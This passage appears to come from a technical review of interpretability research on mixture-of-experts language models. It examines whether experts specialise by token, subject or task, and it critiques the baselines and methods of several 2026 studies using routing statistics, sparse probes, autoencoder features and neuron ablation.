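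In later layers, the token alone does not determine which experts the router chooses. Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding one. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the router chose largely the same experts for both, but the overlap shrank in later layers. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in its model, 86% of the experts for "bank" differed between texts about rivers and texts about finance. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the router's scores are a linear function of the residual stream, so tokens with similar streams go to similar experts. The stream carries information about both the token and its context, so either a shared word or a shared subject can bring two tokens to the same expert.

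### Single neurons inside experts

The fullest case for the task description is *The Expert Strikes Back*, by Jeremy Herbst, Stefan Wermter and Jae Hee Lee. They first asked whether neurons inside experts have cleaner meanings than neurons in dense models. They compared six models of each kind on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX elements, 20 code elements and 10 surface properties such as capital letters.

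They used *sparse probes*. For each concept, they picked the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it, then trained a classifier on those neurons alone. If the classifier succeeds with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the concept. They scored the classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Probes on experts scored higher than probes on dense layers, and the gap was widest at k = 1, where the expert probes often came close to their best score. OLMoE also scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Scores were higher in models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time.

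However, the comparison is biased towards experts. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any layer, or from any expert in any layer for mixture-of-experts models. They therefore chose from 32 candidates for OLMo-7B and 1,024 for OLMoE. The best of 1,024 results will tend to be higher than the best of 32 even if the neurons are no cleaner. The trend with sparsity has the same problem, since Mixtral has 256 candidates and the much sparser Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144.

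They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it, and routing alone can make neurons look selective. This filtering can also leave the data unbalanced. If nine in ten of the remaining tokens have the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept has an F1 of 0.95.

### Labels based on what an expert writes

To label whole experts, Herbst and colleagues needed a measure of how active an expert is. Selection by the router is not enough, because a selected expert may write almost nothing. They used the length of the vector that the expert adds to the stream,

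activity = g × |E(x)|,

where g is the router's weight and E(x) is the expert's output. An expert with a weight of 0.4 and an output of length 1 has an activity of 0.4, while one with a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 10 has an activity of 1. The measure shows how much an expert writes, but not in which direction.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote a label for each expert from 20 of the passages on which the expert was most active, along with the three tokens the expert most promoted at each peak, found by vocabulary projection. Gemini then used the label to try to tell ten more passages on which the expert was active from ten on which other experts were active. Across 14 layers of three models, most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

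That is less impressive than it sounds, because answering yes every time would score 0.67 on this test. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tried the same labelling method on a harder test. They stopped drawing the positive passages from those where the expert was most active, used 85 negatives for every 15 positives, and required the label to match the token in its context. Labels scored 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE, where always answering yes would score 0.26. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the labels describe an expert's strongest activity much better than its ordinary activity.

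Gemini's label for one expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B emphasized the subject of the text instead of the expert's task. It described the expert as handling connectors within "philosophical, legal, or logical propositions". Several of the passages Gemini saw mentioned Socrates or Murphy's law, but the expert was active on explanations and causal reasoning about any topic, including everyday and technical ones. The label scored only 0.30.

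### The attribution test

Herbst and colleagues then tested whether experts promote the words their labels imply. They took ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had Gemini write 20 prompts for each expert from its label alone. Each prompt had a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". They ranked every expert in the layer by how much it directly added to the target's logit. In most cases, the expert the prompt was written for came first or at least in the top eight. For 80% of control prompts, which were written for other experts in the same layer, the router did not select the expert being tested.

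Both figures need a baseline. OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts per token, so any selected expert that raises the target's logit at all is in the top eight. Ranking there shows little more than that, unless the expert ranks first. If the router chose experts at random, it would leave out any given expert on 87.5% of tokens, so being left out of 80% of controls is unremarkable. The contrast between the controls and the experts' own prompts, on which the router consistently selected them, is better evidence.

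The test also can't separate the three descriptions, because a prompt about damage in a role-playing game differs from a control prompt in subject, words and task at once. No one switched an expert off, so the results show the experts' direct contributions, not what the model would do without those experts.

### From firing near a bracket to closing it

The best-known example of a task expert is expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE. It was labeled as closing LaTeX mathematical environments by predicting closing braces, and the label's F1 was 1.0. The expert is most active on symbols such as C and k inside formulas, but it mostly promotes closing braces. Someone who looked only at the tokens that most activate it might have called it an expert on mathematical symbols.

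Herbst and colleagues also compared what each expert receives and promotes with the average for its layer. They sorted the vocabulary into as many as 5,000 clusters and scored the difference from 0 (the same mixture as the layer) to 1 (no overlap). These are their three case studies, all from OLMoE:

| Expert | Most active on | Promotes | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Fragments of names, such as "iy" and "az" | Similar fragments | 0.176 | 0.130 |
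| Layer 14, expert 59 | Words like "and" and "into" in texts on role-playing games | Game terms, such as "raid" and "spell" | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Layer 15, expert 17 | Symbols in LaTeX formulas | Closing braces | 0.065 | 0.349 |

The first expert fits the token description, the second fits the subject description and the third fits the task description. Herbst and colleagues conclude that late experts mainly perform tasks, because output scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. But splitting clusters more finely can never lower this kind of score, so an expert in a narrow subject, such as bees and honey (one of the 5,000 clusters), would show the same pattern.

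Expert 17's function is easier than usual to infer from what it fires on, because it is in layer 15, OLMoE's last. No later layer can reuse or cancel what it writes, so promoting braces is nearly all it can do. That is still weaker evidence for "closes brackets" than for "promotes closing braces", because the expert might promote a brace after any symbol in a formula, where one often comes next, without detecting whether a brace is open. The expert may also make little difference to the prediction. If the brace leads its nearest rival by 6 logits, including 1 from the expert, removing the expert lowers the brace's probability against that rival only from 99.8% to 99.3%. The attribution test did not include this expert, since it covered only layers 4, 9 and 14.

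### Subfields among experts

Two studies from November 2026 found subjects after all, by methods that go beyond counting selections. Zhuo and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with about a million features on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because the layer adds up its experts' outputs, a feature's activation before any cutoff splits exactly into one part per expert, plus an offset:

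f = g₁(e·u₁) + g₂(e·u₂) + … + b,

where e is the feature's encoder vector, each u is an expert's output, each g is its router weight and b is the offset. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and dot products of 4, 1 and 0.5, three experts contribute 2, 0.3 and 0.1, so the first supplies 83% of the total. Zhuo and colleagues say that an expert *dominates* a feature if its average share is at least 20%.

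In each layer, over half of the features had exactly one dominant expert, and most pairs of experts had almost no dominated features in common. For layer 30, GPT-5.5 described up to 2,000 of the features each expert dominated, named each expert from these descriptions and sorted the 128 names into 11 groups. The computing group had 28 experts, and the mathematics and reasoning group had 20. Within these groups, experts covered subfields. Java was the subject of 87% of one expert's descriptions, and geometry was the subject of 78% of another's, compared with 2% in each case for a random sample from the other experts.

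But 36 of the 128 experts fell into groups that are not subjects, such as punctuation and document structure. An expert that closes braces could have been placed in one of those groups, or under mathematics if its features had names like "LaTeX algebra". The method measures which expert writes a feature, but the features' names come partly from the contexts where they fire. The method also discards negative contributions, so it would miss an expert that mainly suppresses features. The names and groups cover one layer of one model.

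Lasy and colleagues gave a fourth, nearly opposite account in October, in which an expert serves many unrelated narrow topics. For each expert, they took the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted whether the router would select it. They then sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert had one subject, its 20 features should share a cluster. They fell into 11.3 clusters on average in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Random assignment would give about 16.6. One expert was active on both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

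Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of models, but the two studies also measured different things. Lasy and colleagues studied what leads the router to select an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues studied what the expert then outputs. An expert could receive very mixed tokens but produce a strong output for only some of them. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by content or by the processing they need.

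### Subjects among neurons

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for subjects in neurons instead. They ranked the neurons in six models by the size of each neuron's output, including the router's weight, on nine groups of texts: chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as both free text and multiple-choice questions, and code as free text. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58% to 74%, depending on the model, between two samples from the same group, and by 15% to 24% between different groups.

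These neurons were spread unevenly over experts that also served other groups. For a typical group, 13% to 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons found only in that group's top set. This would explain why counts of selections show a preference for some subjects but no clear boundaries.

Vocabulary explains only part of the pattern. When Zhou and colleagues used only the 6 to 11 tokens that occur in every group, the gap between within-group and between-group overlap was still 74% to 91% as large. Between-group overlap rose, from 24% to 48% in OLMoE, so the token also matters.

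Removing the top 10% of neurons for code brought scores on two programming tests to almost zero in all six models, while removing a random 10% lowered them far less. This shows that the models need these neurons for code. But Zhou and colleagues tested each altered model only on tasks that matched the removed neurons, so the code neurons might be just as necessary for mathematics.

### Holding the subject fixed and changing the task

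The topic, token and task accounts conflict less than you would expect from their names, because all three can be true of the same expert. An expert can receive mostly mathematical text, be most active on single letters and promote closing braces. The accounts do conflict in what they predict will happen when the subject changes and the task stays the same, or when the task changes and the subject stays the same.

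Zhou and colleagues have data close to this, because four of their subjects come in two formats. These are the average overlaps over all six models and four sizes of top set, from 1% to 12.5%:

| What the two sets of texts share | Overlap of top neurons |
|---|---|
| Subject and format | 61% for free text, 67% for multiple choice |
| Subject only | 35% |
| Format only | 15% for free text, 21% for multiple choice |
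| Neither, with neurons chosen at random | 6% |

Subject and format both matter, and subject seems to matter more. But "multiple choice" is a much broader category than "closing a brace", and one of the four subjects is actually a language. Texts that share both subject and format also come from the same datasets. The figures describe sets of neurons, so they do not establish what any one expert does.

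A sharper test would use a single expert and keep the token fixed as well. For expert 17, every text could end in the letter C. In a formula, the C can follow an open brace, as in `\mathbf{C`, or stand alone. The same is true in a text on nutrition, where an author may or may not put the C of "vitamin C" in bold. The descriptions then make different predictions about when the expert will promote a closing brace:

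| Text before the next token | Mathematics specialist | Responder to "C" | Brace closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, brace open | yes | yes | yes |
| Formula, no brace open | yes | yes | no |
| Nutrition, brace open | no | yes | yes |
| Nutrition, no brace open | no | yes | no |

A mixed result is quite possible, such as an expert that promotes braces only when one is open and only in formulas. Ordinary training doesn't require experts to specialize neatly by topic, token or task. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports experiments in which experts matched tasks clearly only when the researchers added a training objective to encourage this, and accuracy was about the same without that objective.

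An experimenter would also have to remove the expert in the two cases with an open brace and check whether the model still closes the brace. Letting the router choose a replacement would show whether another expert can do the job, while leaving the removed expert's slot empty would show how much the model was relying on it.
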